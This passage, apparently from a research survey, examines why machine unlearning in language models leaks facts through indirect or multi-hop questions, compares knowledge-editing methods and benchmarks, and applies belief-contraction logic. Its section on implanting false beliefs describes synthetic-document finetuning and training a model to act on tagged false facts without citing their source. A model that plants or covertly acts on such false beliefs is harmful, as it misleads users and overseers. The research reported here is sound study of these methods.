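This matters for unlearning because a model that knows both directions may have learned them as two separate facts. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) examines models that overcame the reversal curse by learning to fill in hidden words. The models' internal representations of a fact and its reverse remained far apart, which suggests that they stored the two separately. In one of the two training setups, accuracy on reversed questions was 0% if training had never hidden the item those questions ask for.

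*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports contrary evidence. GPT-5 answered 82.9% of direct questions but only 74% of reversed ones. But when 13 models could choose from a list of answers, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the models they were easier. The paper concludes that the models hold the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one. That fits less well with the idea that the two directions are stored entirely separately, although models trained on so much text may have seen many of the facts in both orders.

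A cautious developer would put both directions of a fact in the forget set, since including both takes little extra work. These studies looked at how models learn facts, not how they forget them, so they don't establish that removing one direction leaves the other in place. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) stresses that the reversed question has to be a true inverse. The inverse of "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" is "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise". Swapping only the names gives "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's mother is Tom Cruise", which is false.

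Testers also need to know which reversed facts the original model could recall. GPT-4 failed to name the child for about two thirds of the parents it had itself supplied. If testers looked only at the answers to those questions after unlearning, they would credit the method with removing something the model already couldn't produce.

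## Why do indirect questions succeed when direct ones fail?

Nobody has established why, but there are three main explanations. The model may store the fact in more than one place, so that unlearning removes only the copy that direct questions use. It may still have the whole fact and have only learned not to say it. Or it may answer the indirect question by a shortcut that never involved the fact. Knowing how a model answers two-hop questions helps in choosing between these explanations.

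### How a model combines two facts

The models in these experiments are transformers, which split text into tokens and pass them through a stack of layers (32 in the smaller Llama models). At each token, every layer updates a list of numbers called the hidden state. One part of each layer seems to supply much of the factual knowledge, and another, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. The layers run once, in a fixed order, for each token the model produces. A model that has to answer immediately must therefore look up both facts in a single pass, finishing the first lookup early enough for later layers to do the second. Researchers call this latent reasoning because the model doesn't write out the steps.

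To complete the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, which the prompt depends on but never mentions.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for each step separately. They found strong evidence that describing a bridge entity makes a model recall it internally. They found moderate evidence, on average, that the model then uses what it knows about the bridge. For some types of relation, though, both steps occurred in more than 80% of prompts. Larger models were better at the first step but not at the second.

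Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, located the two steps in the model. They used Patchscopes, a technique that copies a hidden state into a different prompt so that the model describes what it represents. If the model then writes "John Lennon", the hidden state contained Lennon in a form the model can read. On questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity first became readable around layer 9 on average, at the end of the phrase describing it. The final answer became readable between layers 13 and 14, at the end of the question.

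Because the second lookup comes later, it can fail even if the model knows both facts. Biran and colleagues copied hidden states from later layers into earlier ones and let the model continue from there, which gave it more layers to work with. This corrected 32% to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the token. They counted an answer as corrected if any pair of layers worked, so the figures show what the models could have done with better timing rather than a practical fix.

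Changing the bridge and seeing whether the answer changes is better evidence that a model uses the bridge than finding it in a hidden state. Anthropic did this in research it announced in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). According to a summary by DeepLearning.AI, *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" using an internal representation of Texas. When the researchers replaced it with the representation of California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

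Models follow the order of the steps less closely in longer chains. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Layer-Order Inversion* that on four-hop questions, the final answer became readable in Llama 3 8B at about layer 4, slightly before the first bridge entity. They did not see this reversal on two-hop questions. They suggest that the model recalls many related items at once from the wording of the whole question and picks out the answer in later layers, so it doesn't have to complete every step in order.

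### The limits of latent reasoning

Models are much worse at combining facts than at recalling them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The models learned each fact and could combine them when they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to name the birthplace of Russ's spouse immediately.

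The result depended heavily on how the models had learned the facts. Llama 3 8B could combine some pairs of facts if both had appeared in the same training document. When the first fact was invented but the second was real, it also got about 20% of questions right, such as who created a fictional person's favourite programming language. Shortcuts can't explain that success, since no earlier text connected the invented person with the language's creator.

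Balesni and colleagues suspect that the bridge entity has to play two roles that training teaches separately. The model learns "Hay" as an answer to produce in one fact and as a subject to look up in the other, and the two representations may not match. They also trained the first set of facts into the lower layers and the second set into higher ones, so that the lookups could run in the right order, but the models still failed. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar mismatch, in which lower layers represent the bridge correctly but upper layers have mostly learned to turn it into an output.

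Newer models are considerably better at this. In January 2026, Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested models on questions such as which element has the atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. The questions were designed to be hard to guess. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop ones, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% and 34%. No model did much better than chance on four hops. Gemini's two-hop score was only 46% without filler, meaning extra text with no useful content, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300. (Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns written reasoning off, so Greenblatt had to use a workaround, and there is a small chance that some hidden reasoning inflated its scores.)

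Most of the unlearning experiments used models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer, which may fail a multi-hop question simply because they can't combine the facts. A stronger model might reveal more after the same unlearning.

### Does unlearning miss some of the layers?

Shah and colleagues found that two-hop and three-hop questions recovered more forgotten facts than direct questions did, and they used Patchscopes to look for the reason. They compared a direct prompt for the author of *The Shining* with a two-hop prompt for the author of the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance. With the direct prompt, Stephen King became readable in the middle layers. With the two-hop prompt, *The Shining* became readable in layers 1 to 11 and King in layers 12 to 32. They infer that unlearning mainly damages the route through the middle layers that the model uses for direct questions, and leaves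 intact the later layers where it retrieves the same fact for two-hop questions.

They call this only a "candidate explanation". The layer ranges come from a single example in one model, before any unlearning. They add, without giving figures, that after unlearning the model could hardly resolve direct questions but still resolved both steps of two-hop questions. Patchscopes also shows where an entity becomes readable, which may not be where the model stores the fact or where unlearning changed the weights.

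The two routes may not be as separate as the explanation requires. Layers 12 to 32 include much of the middle of the model, and the answer to a two-hop question typically became readable near the middle in Biran and colleagues' much larger sample, which came from a Llama model that also has 32 layers. A more convincing test would restore an unlearned model's original weights a few layers at a time to see which layers bring back the direct answer.

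One of Shah and colleagues' own results is also hard to explain this way. They tested in-context unlearning, which only adds an instruction to the prompt to respond as if the model no longer knew about the person. This changes no weights, so every layer keeps its knowledge, yet the model still revealed more in response to the longer questions. In that case, at least, the instruction must have blocked the answer less effectively when the question was indirect.

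### Do the two questions depend on the same weights?

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, measured how far two questions depend on the same weights. They studied knowledge editing, which replaces a fact instead of removing it. If an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, for example, the model should also start to say that he speaks Arabic. Their measure, GradSim, compares the gradients of two facts:

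GradSim = cos(∇P(a₁ | q₁), ∇P(a₂ | q₂))

Here P(a₁ | q₁) is the probability that the model gives answer a₁ to question q₁. Its gradient, ∇P, lists how much that probability would change with a small change in each weight. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Basic calculus shows why this could matter for unlearning. Suppose a developer makes the target answer less likely by moving the weights a very small distance ε directly against its gradient. The probability of the other answer then falls by approximately

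ε · |∇P(a₂ | q₂)| · GradSim

If GradSim is near zero, the second answer barely changes. The model could therefore still answer a longer question after unlearning because that answer depends on different weights, even if those weights are in the same layers. But real unlearning takes many steps, and the gradients change along the way.

Qin and colleagues tested two editing methods on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B. Edits carried over better to related facts when GradSim was higher, with a correlation of up to 0.85. They caution that they haven't shown causation. The results also fall into two clusters, which they attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits, and a gap between two clusters can produce a high correlation even if the relationship within each is weak.

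They then used GradSim to examine three kinds of failure:

- **Negation.** After the edit, the models completed "Leonardo is not a citizen of" with "Syria". GradSim between the original statement and its negation was very high, so an edit that made "Syria" more likely in one also made it more likely in the other.
- **Repeating the new answer.** The models also said "Syria" when asked which language DiCaprio speaks. The edited fact had a higher GradSim with that wrong answer than with "Arabic".
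- **Other languages.** Edits to a Chinese and English model, Baichuan, carried over poorly from one language to the other, and GradSim was mostly near zero.

The paper's abstract links all these failures to low GradSim, but GradSim was high in the negation case. In all three cases, answers with similar gradients change together, whether or not logic requires it. This could also explain why forgetting in one language carries over to some languages but hardly affects others.

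But Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation with GradSim for facts that an edit should have left alone. If shared weights were the whole explanation, these facts should also have changed more when GradSim was high, because nothing in the weights marks which facts are supposed to change. This makes GradSim less promising for predicting collateral loss. The study also didn't test unlearning.

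### Telling the explanations apart

The three explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Effect of unlearning on the fact | What one would expect |
|---|---|---|
| Several copies | Removes one copy and leaves others | Leaks depend on where the target comes in the chain, and stop once the developer has removed every copy |
| Suppressed answer | Leaves the fact in place but stops the model from saying it | The fact is still readable in the hidden states, and leaks most when the model can use it without saying it |
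| Shortcut | May remove the fact entirely | Changing the bridge entity doesn't change the answer, and a retrained reference might also answer correctly |

The best evidence for suppression comes from editing. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, fine-tuned models on new facts, such as a new country of citizenship for a person. The models stated the new facts almost perfectly. But Qwen2.5-7B was right only about 30% of the time on questions that used a new fact as an intermediate step, such as who is the head of state of that person's country. Before fine-tuning, it had answered 54% of the same questions correctly using its original facts.

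The hidden states suggest that fine-tuning taught the model to say a new word without changing what the rest of the computation used. At layer 24 of 28, the hidden state for the phrase describing the person's country was closer to the new country than to the old one in only 38% of cases, up from 23% before the edit. Shi then replaced that hidden state with the model's own representation of the new country. This raised accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions from between 21% and 28%, depending on the editing method, to about 55%, which suggests that the model could still do the second lookup.

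Unlearning may work in a similar way. A model trained not to output "Wyatt" when asked for Camila's child could still represent "Camila's child" as Wyatt internally, and then give his birthplace. This fits Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that target facts remained in the intermediate layers of unlearned models. It fits less well with Shah and colleagues' main example, in which the model has to output the forgotten name, "Stephen King", at the end of the chain. In Shi's experiments, ordinary fine-tuning already worked 81% to 89% of the time when the new fact was the final answer. If suppression is the main cause of leaks, unlearned models should leak much more when the target comes early in the chain than when it comes last.

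Shortcuts almost certainly account for some of the leaks. Balesni and colleagues note that Anthropic's researchers found shortcut circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku alongside two-step ones. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that shortcut-like memorisation is widespread in modern models. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which models still answered some multi-hop questions after researchers removed the first fact.

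Anthropic's Dallas test could distinguish shortcuts from the other two explanations. A researcher would take an unlearned model that still answers a two-hop question, replace the bridge entity in its hidden states and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably isn't using the bridge. None of the studies described here ran this test on an unlearned model. For now, the evidence is stronger for suppression than for separate copies in different layers, but a single model may well reveal supposedly forgotten facts in all three ways.

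### When the model writes out its reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning doesn't have to do both lookups in one pass. It writes down the bridge entity, reads it back as text and then looks up the next fact, so one multi-hop question becomes several direct ones. This is why the models in Balesni and colleagues' experiment could combine invented facts only when they wrote out their reasoning.

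Reasoning in written steps could help or hurt unlearning. If the model has to write out the target fact as one of its steps, it must answer almost the same question that unlearning trained it to fail, so leaks that depend on late layers should become rarer. But the model also gets more chances to recall the fact from a different cue or work it out from supporting facts. In Maharjan and Liu's experiment, Qwen3-8B usually named Elon Musk in its reasoning, and the remaining steps then needed only other facts about him.

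Shah and colleagues compared two-hop questions with and without examples that showed the model how to solve them step by step. Averaged over 12 unlearning methods, the models gave the forgotten answer 27.0% of the time without the examples and 26.9% with them. This is another problem for the layer explanation. A model that has already written "The Shining" only has to name its author, so the figure should have dropped towards the 20% for direct questions. The models may not have followed the steps properly, or the unlearning may not have carried over to the wording of a reasoning step.

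A test that demands an immediate answer can therefore miss facts that the same model would reveal if it had room to reason.

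## What happens to the consequences when a fact is edited instead of removed?

After an edit, a model usually gives the new answer to the direct question, but its answers about many related facts that should also change either stay the same or change incorrectly. Researchers found this problem in knowledge editing before anyone looked for it in unlearning, and some unlearning tests reuse data from the editing research.

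Knowledge editing replaces the object of a triple by changing a small part of the model's weights. For example, when Lionel Messi moved from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, (Lionel Messi, team, Paris Saint-Germain) had to become (Lionel Messi, team, Inter Miami).

One of the best-known methods, ROME, treats part of a layer as a lookup table. The hidden state for "Lionel Messi" acts as a key, k, and the layer's weights, W, turn it into a value, Wk, which later layers use to answer questions about him. The developer works out a value v that would make the model say "Inter Miami", then adds a correction Δ to the weights so that

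(W + Δ)k = v

The smallest correction that does this is Δ = (v − Wk)kᵀ / |k|². It changes the output for any other key k′ by

(v − Wk) · (k·k′) / |k|²

Whether another fact changes therefore depends on how much its key overlaps with Messi's. (ROME itself uses a more elaborate formula that disturbs other keys less, and its successor MEMIT makes many edits at once.)

### Six tests of an edit

Messi's transfer also changes the league he plays in and probably the country he lives in. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) called these further changes ripple effects and proposed six criteria for testing them. Their main example gives the musician Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

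| Criterion | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Facts that follow from the edit by a rule | Prince is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling |
| Compositionality I | Chains that continue from the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | Chains that reach the edited fact from another subject | Carminowe is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records |
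| Subject aliasing | The same fact under another name | Carminowe is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson |
| Preservation | Other correct answers to the same question | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Other facts about the subject | Prince's mother is still the same person |

The first four criteria cover equivalents and consequences, and the last two cover collateral loss.

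Cohen and colleagues built a benchmark, RippleEdits, around these criteria. It contains 2,000 facts newly added to the Wikidata database, which a model may not have learned, and 2,000 false edits, such as making London the capital of France. The paper's abstract gives a total of 5,000 edits. Half of the false edits concern popular subjects. Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 test questions, all within two steps of the edited fact.

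Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and a third method, MEND, on models with up to 20 billion parameters. They counted only edits that had worked on the direct question, and only test questions for which the model had known the original facts. Even so, average scores ranged from 38% to 66%. Accuracy on aliases was at least 86.8% in every setting, but accuracy on logical generalization varied widely. With ROME on GPT-J, it was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. They suggest that popular subjects are harder because more facts depend on them.

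The best method, in-context editing, changed no weights. It puts the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", and then asks the question. It beat ROME by 29 points on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and by more than 10 on GPT-NeoX. GPT-3 averaged between 77.7% and 90.3% this way, although it did poorly on logical generalization, partly because it often declined to answer. A model can evidently work out many consequences of a new fact when the fact is in its prompt, but changing its weights to produce the new answer doesn't give it the same ability.

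### Chains after an edit

*MQuAKE*, the source of Choi and colleagues' chains of facts, tests whether an edited model can answer questions that depend on the edited facts. The researchers change at least one fact in a chain, then follow the chain through Wikidata again to find the new answer. Each question has three wordings, written by a language model, and an edited model passes if it answers any of them correctly. GPT-J answered 40.5% of the questions correctly before editing, but gave the new answer to only 7.0% after edits with MEMIT.

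Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025) later audited the dataset in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED* and found serious faults. The most common is that the edits clash. For example, one case makes the actor Kamal Haasan an American citizen, while another expects an answer based on his real citizenship. If researchers apply all 3,000 cases of the standard test set at once, 998 of them contain a fact that another case has changed. If they apply 100 edits and also test the unedited questions, clashes affect 67% of all cases, and 76% in a companion set of real changes over time. In another 672 of the 3,000 cases, all three wordings of the question leave out a link in the chain of facts. One should ask about the religion of Albert Mohler's employer but asks about Mohler's own.

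These faults matter most for comparing methods. GWalk, which keeps the edits in a small knowledge graph outside the model, scored 36.1% on the original set and 57.4% on the corrected one, while MeLLo, a weaker method, scored about 14% on both. But the faults can't explain the drop from 40.5% to 7.0%. Those figures come from a revised version of the paper, after the MQuAKE team had removed the clashes between edits, and the missing links affect less than a quarter of the cases.

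One explanation for the collapse, similar to Shah and colleagues' explanation for unlearning, is that the edits miss some of the layers where models look up facts. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that models look up a fact in deeper layers when the question only implies its subject. ROME and MEMIT change early layers, as *CaKE* (2025) notes, while the newer IFMET changes both early and late ones. Missed layers don't seem to be the whole problem, though. They should make edits fail more often when the edited fact comes second in a chain, where its subject is only implied, but in Cohen and colleagues' tests of ROME on GPT-2, accuracy was 37.9% when the edited fact came first and 37.7% when it came second.

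### Editing in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods mostly try to edit related facts along with the target fact. ChainEdit (2025) uses logical rules to identify which other facts should change. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (June 2026), Huang, Liu and colleagues tested five editing methods on GPT-J. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did, but the models lost 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same.

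The two sides are connected through the keys. Facts with keys close to the edited one are more likely to change, whether they should or not. Huang and colleagues found the most damage where the facts to keep were densely packed around the edit. Facts that should change did best at a moderate distance, possibly because very similar keys are hard to send to different values. (These are correlations, as the researchers point out.)

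Their own method, joint neighborhood optimization (JNO), plans a new value vᵢ for the edited fact and each related fact that should change, before it touches the weights. It chooses the values that minimise

Σ −log P(oᵢ* | vᵢ) + α Σ (1 + dᵢ) |vᵢ − Wkᵢ|² + β Σ sᵢⱼ |vᵢ − vⱼ|²

The first term makes the model give the new answers, oᵢ*. The second keeps each change small, especially if the fact's key is similar to the key of a fact to preserve, as measured by dᵢ. The third keeps the new values close together where their keys are close, as measured by sᵢⱼ. α and β are settings. If the planned values still don't produce the right answers, JNO doesn't make the edit.

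The table shows results on Llama 3 8B after 839 edits to popular subjects, made in batches of ten to the same model.

| Method | Direct question | Logical generalization | Reasoning | Aliases | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.3 | 53.8 | 37.3 | 58.2 | 36.1 |
| MEMIT | 95.2 | 58.3 | 38.9 | 61.1 | 43.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.2 | 60.5 | 43.2 | 62.6 | 55.7 |
| AlphaEdit with ChainEdit | 98.9 | 62.7 | 47.5 | 67.1 | 55.6 |
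| SAKE | 99.1 | 62.5 | 49.3 | 66.4 | 58.7 |
| JNO | 96.2 | 72.1 | 58.2 | 73.3 | 72.4 |

JNO is clearly better on everything except the direct question, but it still gets about four in ten reasoning questions wrong. Huang and colleagues also made the test easier by giving every method the related facts to edit as well as the requested one, so the scores don't show how far a change to a single fact spreads by itself.

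JNO refused 3.7% of the edits. Without the refusals, its logical generalization score dropped from 72.1% to 66.4%. A refused edit can't produce new consequences, so refusing must have helped by protecting the other edits. One bad edit can apparently damage many facts when all the edits are made to the same model.

Methods that don't change the model's weights have done much better on multi-hop questions. *RIPPLECOT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) puts the new fact in the prompt with five worked examples that go through a chain of facts step by step. Vicuna-7B then answered 87.3% of MQuAKE's questions correctly, compared with 20.6% for plain in-context editing. The examples also came from MQuAKE, so part of the gain may reflect familiarity with the format. On RippleEdits, GPT-J scored 47.5% with this method, slightly less than with MEMIT.

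### Does the model believe the new fact?

A model may repeat a new fact, and even apply it, while treating it as false elsewhere. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied this by measuring belief depth, which is how much an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. A deeply held fact should affect related tasks, survive challenges and resemble a true statement in the model's hidden states.

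One false fact the researchers taught the model was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's equipment budget, which depends on how fast ovens wear out. They also told the model that it had just learned something false, and had a second model argue with it over four turns.

They tried three ways of implanting 24 such facts in Llama 3.3 70B. AlphaEdit, which changes specific weights, often planted one aspect of a fact without a coherent belief around it. Convincing prompts made the model use the fact in related tasks, but it often gave the fact up under pressure. Synthetic document finetuning worked best. It trains the model on tens of thousands of invented articles, textbook passages and other documents written as if the fact were true. The model then usually applied the fact several reasoning steps away and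 defended it in debate, and it represented the fact as true and the original one as false.

The exceptions were implanted facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Stricter tests of the hidden states could also distinguish most implanted facts from real ones, but not the most plausible, such as invented recent events.

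Synthetic documents probably work better partly because they contain many of the edited fact's consequences. Before writing them, Slocum and colleagues described a world in which the fact was true, including background and implications. The model then doesn't have to derive everything from one sentence, but a developer has to decide what follows from the fact. Slocum and colleagues note that changing the law of gravity, for example, means deciding whether a year on Earth would still be the same length.

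Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to avoid a new training run for every fact. They trained one model on documents about 10,000 false facts, with each document's fact in a special tag at the start of the prompt. On simple questions, the model then acted on new facts in the tag 86% of the time without mentioning where they came from, up from 9% before training. But when challenged, it abandoned them more easily than models trained on documents about a single fact. The single-fact models, however, became worse at telling real people and places from invented ones.

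### What should a rational believer change?

All these tests depend on somebody knowing which facts should change. In *RippleEdits*, that can be unclear even for Prince. Cohen and colleagues say that a new sibling shouldn't change who his mother is. Yet under one of their rules for generating questions, siblings share a mother, which would make Carminowe's mother Prince's mother as well. The edit doesn't specify whether Carminowe is a half-brother or now has Prince's mother.

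Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that this difficulty is widespread. Knowledge editing is a form of belief revision, which philosophers have studied for decades without agreeing on how to do it. Suppose a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Philosophers have proposed choosing the possibility most similar to the world as we know it, but it is often unclear which one that is, for example if the moon turned out to be made of cheese.

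What a model should conclude also depends on what else it believes, and no test they knew of had taken this into account. They also question whether a language model has beliefs to revise. It may imitate the many people who wrote its training text, and an edit might then change one writer's apparent view but not another's. And because the model learned by predicting text that never changed, nothing taught it how to revise one belief in light of another.

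To get a definite standard, Hase and colleagues trained a small model on an artificial world in which some facts make others more likely. Where someone studied, for instance, affects their probable occupation. They then calculated what an ideal reasoner would believe after each edit, using Bayesian probability:

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) · P(school)

The sum runs over all the schools the person might have attended. One edit changed the school of Grace Stone Coates, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The model learned the new school but not the new occupation. Across all the edits that should have changed a second answer, the model was right about the edited fact every time and about the second fact 1% of the time.

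This is a striking failure, but the standard is open to question because the ideal reasoner predicts Coates's occupation only from her school. Somebody who had read many times that she was a producer could reasonably still believe it after learning that she studied elsewhere. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that there are many ways to design such a reasoner. Their model was also very small, and even before the edits it hadn't learned what words like "and" and "not" mean.

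### How far the comparison with unlearning goes

In both editing and unlearning, a developer changes a model's answers to a few questions and hopes that the related facts that should change will also change, while the rest stay the same. The results from editing give good reason to doubt that this will happen on its own. They also suggest that making a model forget a fact thoroughly may require training it on the fact's consequences, and that this training can damage other related facts.

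But an edit provides a new value, which forgetting does not. Suppose a developer changes Wyatt Ross's mother from Camila Flores to Dana Reyes. The right answer to "Where does Wyatt's mother live?" is then wherever Dana lives. If the developer instead removes the fact that Camila is his mother, no new mother replaces her. Perhaps the model should say that it doesn't know, or perhaps it may still make the guess that someone who had never heard of Camila would make. Almost every consequence of a removal is unclear, whereas the unclear consequences of edits that Hase and colleagues describe are mixed in with many clear ones.

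Hase and colleagues discuss a related problem with negative edits. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, we would have little idea where he did live. Removing a fact gives the model even less information than denying it would. The developer wants the model to stop believing that Camila is Wyatt's mother, not to believe that she isn't. Philosophers call this contraction and treat it separately from revision.

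The difference also affects what the scores mean. Answering "unknown" is a failure for an edited model, but it may be what the developer wanted from an unlearned one. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures of ROME on each of three models. Depending on the model, 20.5% to 27% of the failures gave the old answer, and the rest avoided answering or were wrong or irrelevant. The sample included facts that should have stayed the same, for which the old answer would have been correct, so the share must be higher among the consequences alone. Still, a score of 40% on consequences doesn't mean that the other 60% of answers reveal the old fact.

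Supporting facts are a bigger problem for removal than for editing. Xavier is married to Camila and is Wyatt's father, which still suggests that Camila is Wyatt's mother. After an edit, this guess conflicts with a stated fact about Dana, and a consistent model should answer with the stated fact, but a removal leaves nothing that conflicts with the guess. The RippleEdits criteria mainly test what follows from the new fact, and none of them tests whether the old fact can be inferred from what remains.

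A developer could avoid the gap by replacing the target fact with a plausible falsehood. Sutradhar and Roger mention that researchers have used synthetic documents in this way to make models unlearn dangerous knowledge. Questions about the fact's consequences then have definite answers again, and Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that the replacement could become deeply embedded if it is believable. However, the model would then treat the falsehood as true and repeat it. That may be acceptable for a toxin recipe, but it is much harder to defend for a fact about someone's mother.

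## Should the consequences of a forgotten fact be forgotten too?

Logic doesn't require a model to forget every consequence of a forgotten fact. In the standard theory of giving up beliefs, a belief is gone only when it no longer follows from those that remain, so some of the beliefs that imply it have to go too, but most of its consequences can stay. Critics of the theory argue that a consequence should also go if nothing else supports it, and some tests of unlearning require every consequence to go.

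Suppose a developer makes a model forget that Tom Cruise is an American citizen. The three views disagree on whether the model should still be able to answer "Which continent is Tom Cruise's country in?", a question from the FaithUn tests.

### What giving up a belief involves

The standard theory comes from Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, and philosophers call it AGM after them. Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied changes in legal codes, where repealing a law similarly achieves little if the remaining laws still imply it.

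AGM represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, and assumes that K is deductively closed, meaning that it contains everything that follows from its sentences. If K contains the facts that Cruise is an American citizen and that the United States is in North America, it must also contain the fact that his country is in North America. Logicians write the deductive closure of a set A, which is everything that follows from A, as Cn(A), so K is closed if K = Cn(K).

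Nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs. The philosopher Isaac Levi therefore took the belief set K to contain what a person is committed to believing, whether or not they have worked it out. Language models also fall short of closure, since they often fail to combine two facts they have learned. Closure still matters for unlearning because a user can get both facts from the model and combine them.

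The AGM term for removing a belief p is contraction, and K ÷ p stands for what remains. It should satisfy six postulates:

- Closure: K ÷ p contains everything that follows from it.
- Success: K ÷ p doesn't imply p, unless p is a logical truth.
- Inclusion: K ÷ p contains nothing that wasn't in K.
- Vacuity: if p wasn't in K to begin with, nothing changes.
- Extensionality: removing either of two logically equivalent sentences has the same result.
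- Recovery: adding p back restores everything that was in K.

Some unlearning failures break these rules. A model that forgets an author's real prize and makes up another violates inclusion, and one that forgets a fact in one wording but still recalls it in others violates extensionality.

Success requires removing at least one belief from any set of beliefs that together imply p, since otherwise p would still follow. A consequence of p can stay as long as the remaining beliefs don't imply p.

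Let p be "Cruise is an American citizen" and c be "Cruise's country is in North America". A closed set that contains p also contains "if c, then p", because a conditional with a true conclusion is true in ordinary logic. Keeping both c and this conditional would bring p back, so a believer who gives up p must also give up c or the conditional. Either choice is compatible with the postulates.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) represents a set of beliefs as all the possible worlds in which those beliefs are true. Giving up p then means admitting some worlds in which p is false. The believer keeps c if Cruise is Canadian, Mexican or from elsewhere in North America in all of the added worlds, but gives it up if he is French or Kenyan in some of them. In one version of the theory, the believer admits the worlds closest to those already accepted, but the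 postulates don't determine whether a world with a Canadian Cruise is closer than one with a French Cruise.

### The dispute over recovery

Recovery is meant to keep losses small. Someone who stops believing that she has a dollar in her pocket, and then finds it, seems to end up with the beliefs she started with. But recovery is the most disputed of the postulates. Hansson (1991) criticized it in *Belief contraction without recovery*, and his best-known counterexample concerns Cleopatra.

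A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then explains that the book is a historical novel, so the reader stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. Later, a reliable source says that she had a child. According to recovery, the reader must now believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, although the source mentioned neither.

Fermé (1998) explains why in *On the Logic of Theory Change*. To satisfy recovery, the reader must keep believing throughout that if Cleopatra had a son or a daughter, she had both. When the reader then learns that she had a child, it follows that she had both a son and a daughter.

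Recovery is a poor goal for privacy, whatever its merits for a rational believer, because a leftover conditional like this would let an unlearned model leak private information. Suppose Camila Flores wants a model to forget that she has a child. It must also forget her son's name, since "Wyatt is Camila's child" implies that she has one. But a model that satisfied recovery would keep the conditional "if Camila has a child, it is Wyatt", so anyone who mentioned in a prompt that she has a child could get his name.

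Recovery is difficult to do without if beliefs have to be closed under logical consequence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most plausible alternative is severe withdrawal, which keeps only beliefs held more firmly than the one removed. This can remove unrelated beliefs. For example, if a scholar believes that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, giving up the firmer belief would make her lose the other as well. The encyclopedia still lists finding a plausible contraction without recovery for closed sets as an open problem.

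### Beliefs that depended on the one removed

A different solution is to separate the beliefs that someone holds independently, called a belief base, from those that follow from them. According to Rott's *Just Because*, Hansson argued for working with bases because logically closed sets are too large and too tightly connected for local changes.

A base can contain Cruise's citizenship and the location of the United States without containing his continent, which follows from them. Removing his citizenship then removes his continent automatically. Recovery also fails, as it should in the Cleopatra case.

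Fuhrmann (1991), in *Theory contraction through base contraction*, proposed a rule called the filtering condition. Under this rule, someone who drops one belief so that another no longer follows should also drop anything they believed "just because" they believed the first.

Under Rott's definition, someone holds a consequence "just because" of the target if every set of their basic beliefs that implies the consequence also implies the target. Suppose a model learned that Cruise is American and that he was born in Syracuse, New York, and it also has a rule that people born in the United States are citizens. It can then infer his continent in two ways, but both depend on his citizenship, so the continent must be forgotten too. If the model had also learned from a text that called him "a North American actor", it could keep the continent, because that text supports the continent without implying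 his citizenship. Rott adds that filtering tends to remove more than the minimum, contrary to the usual spirit of AGM.

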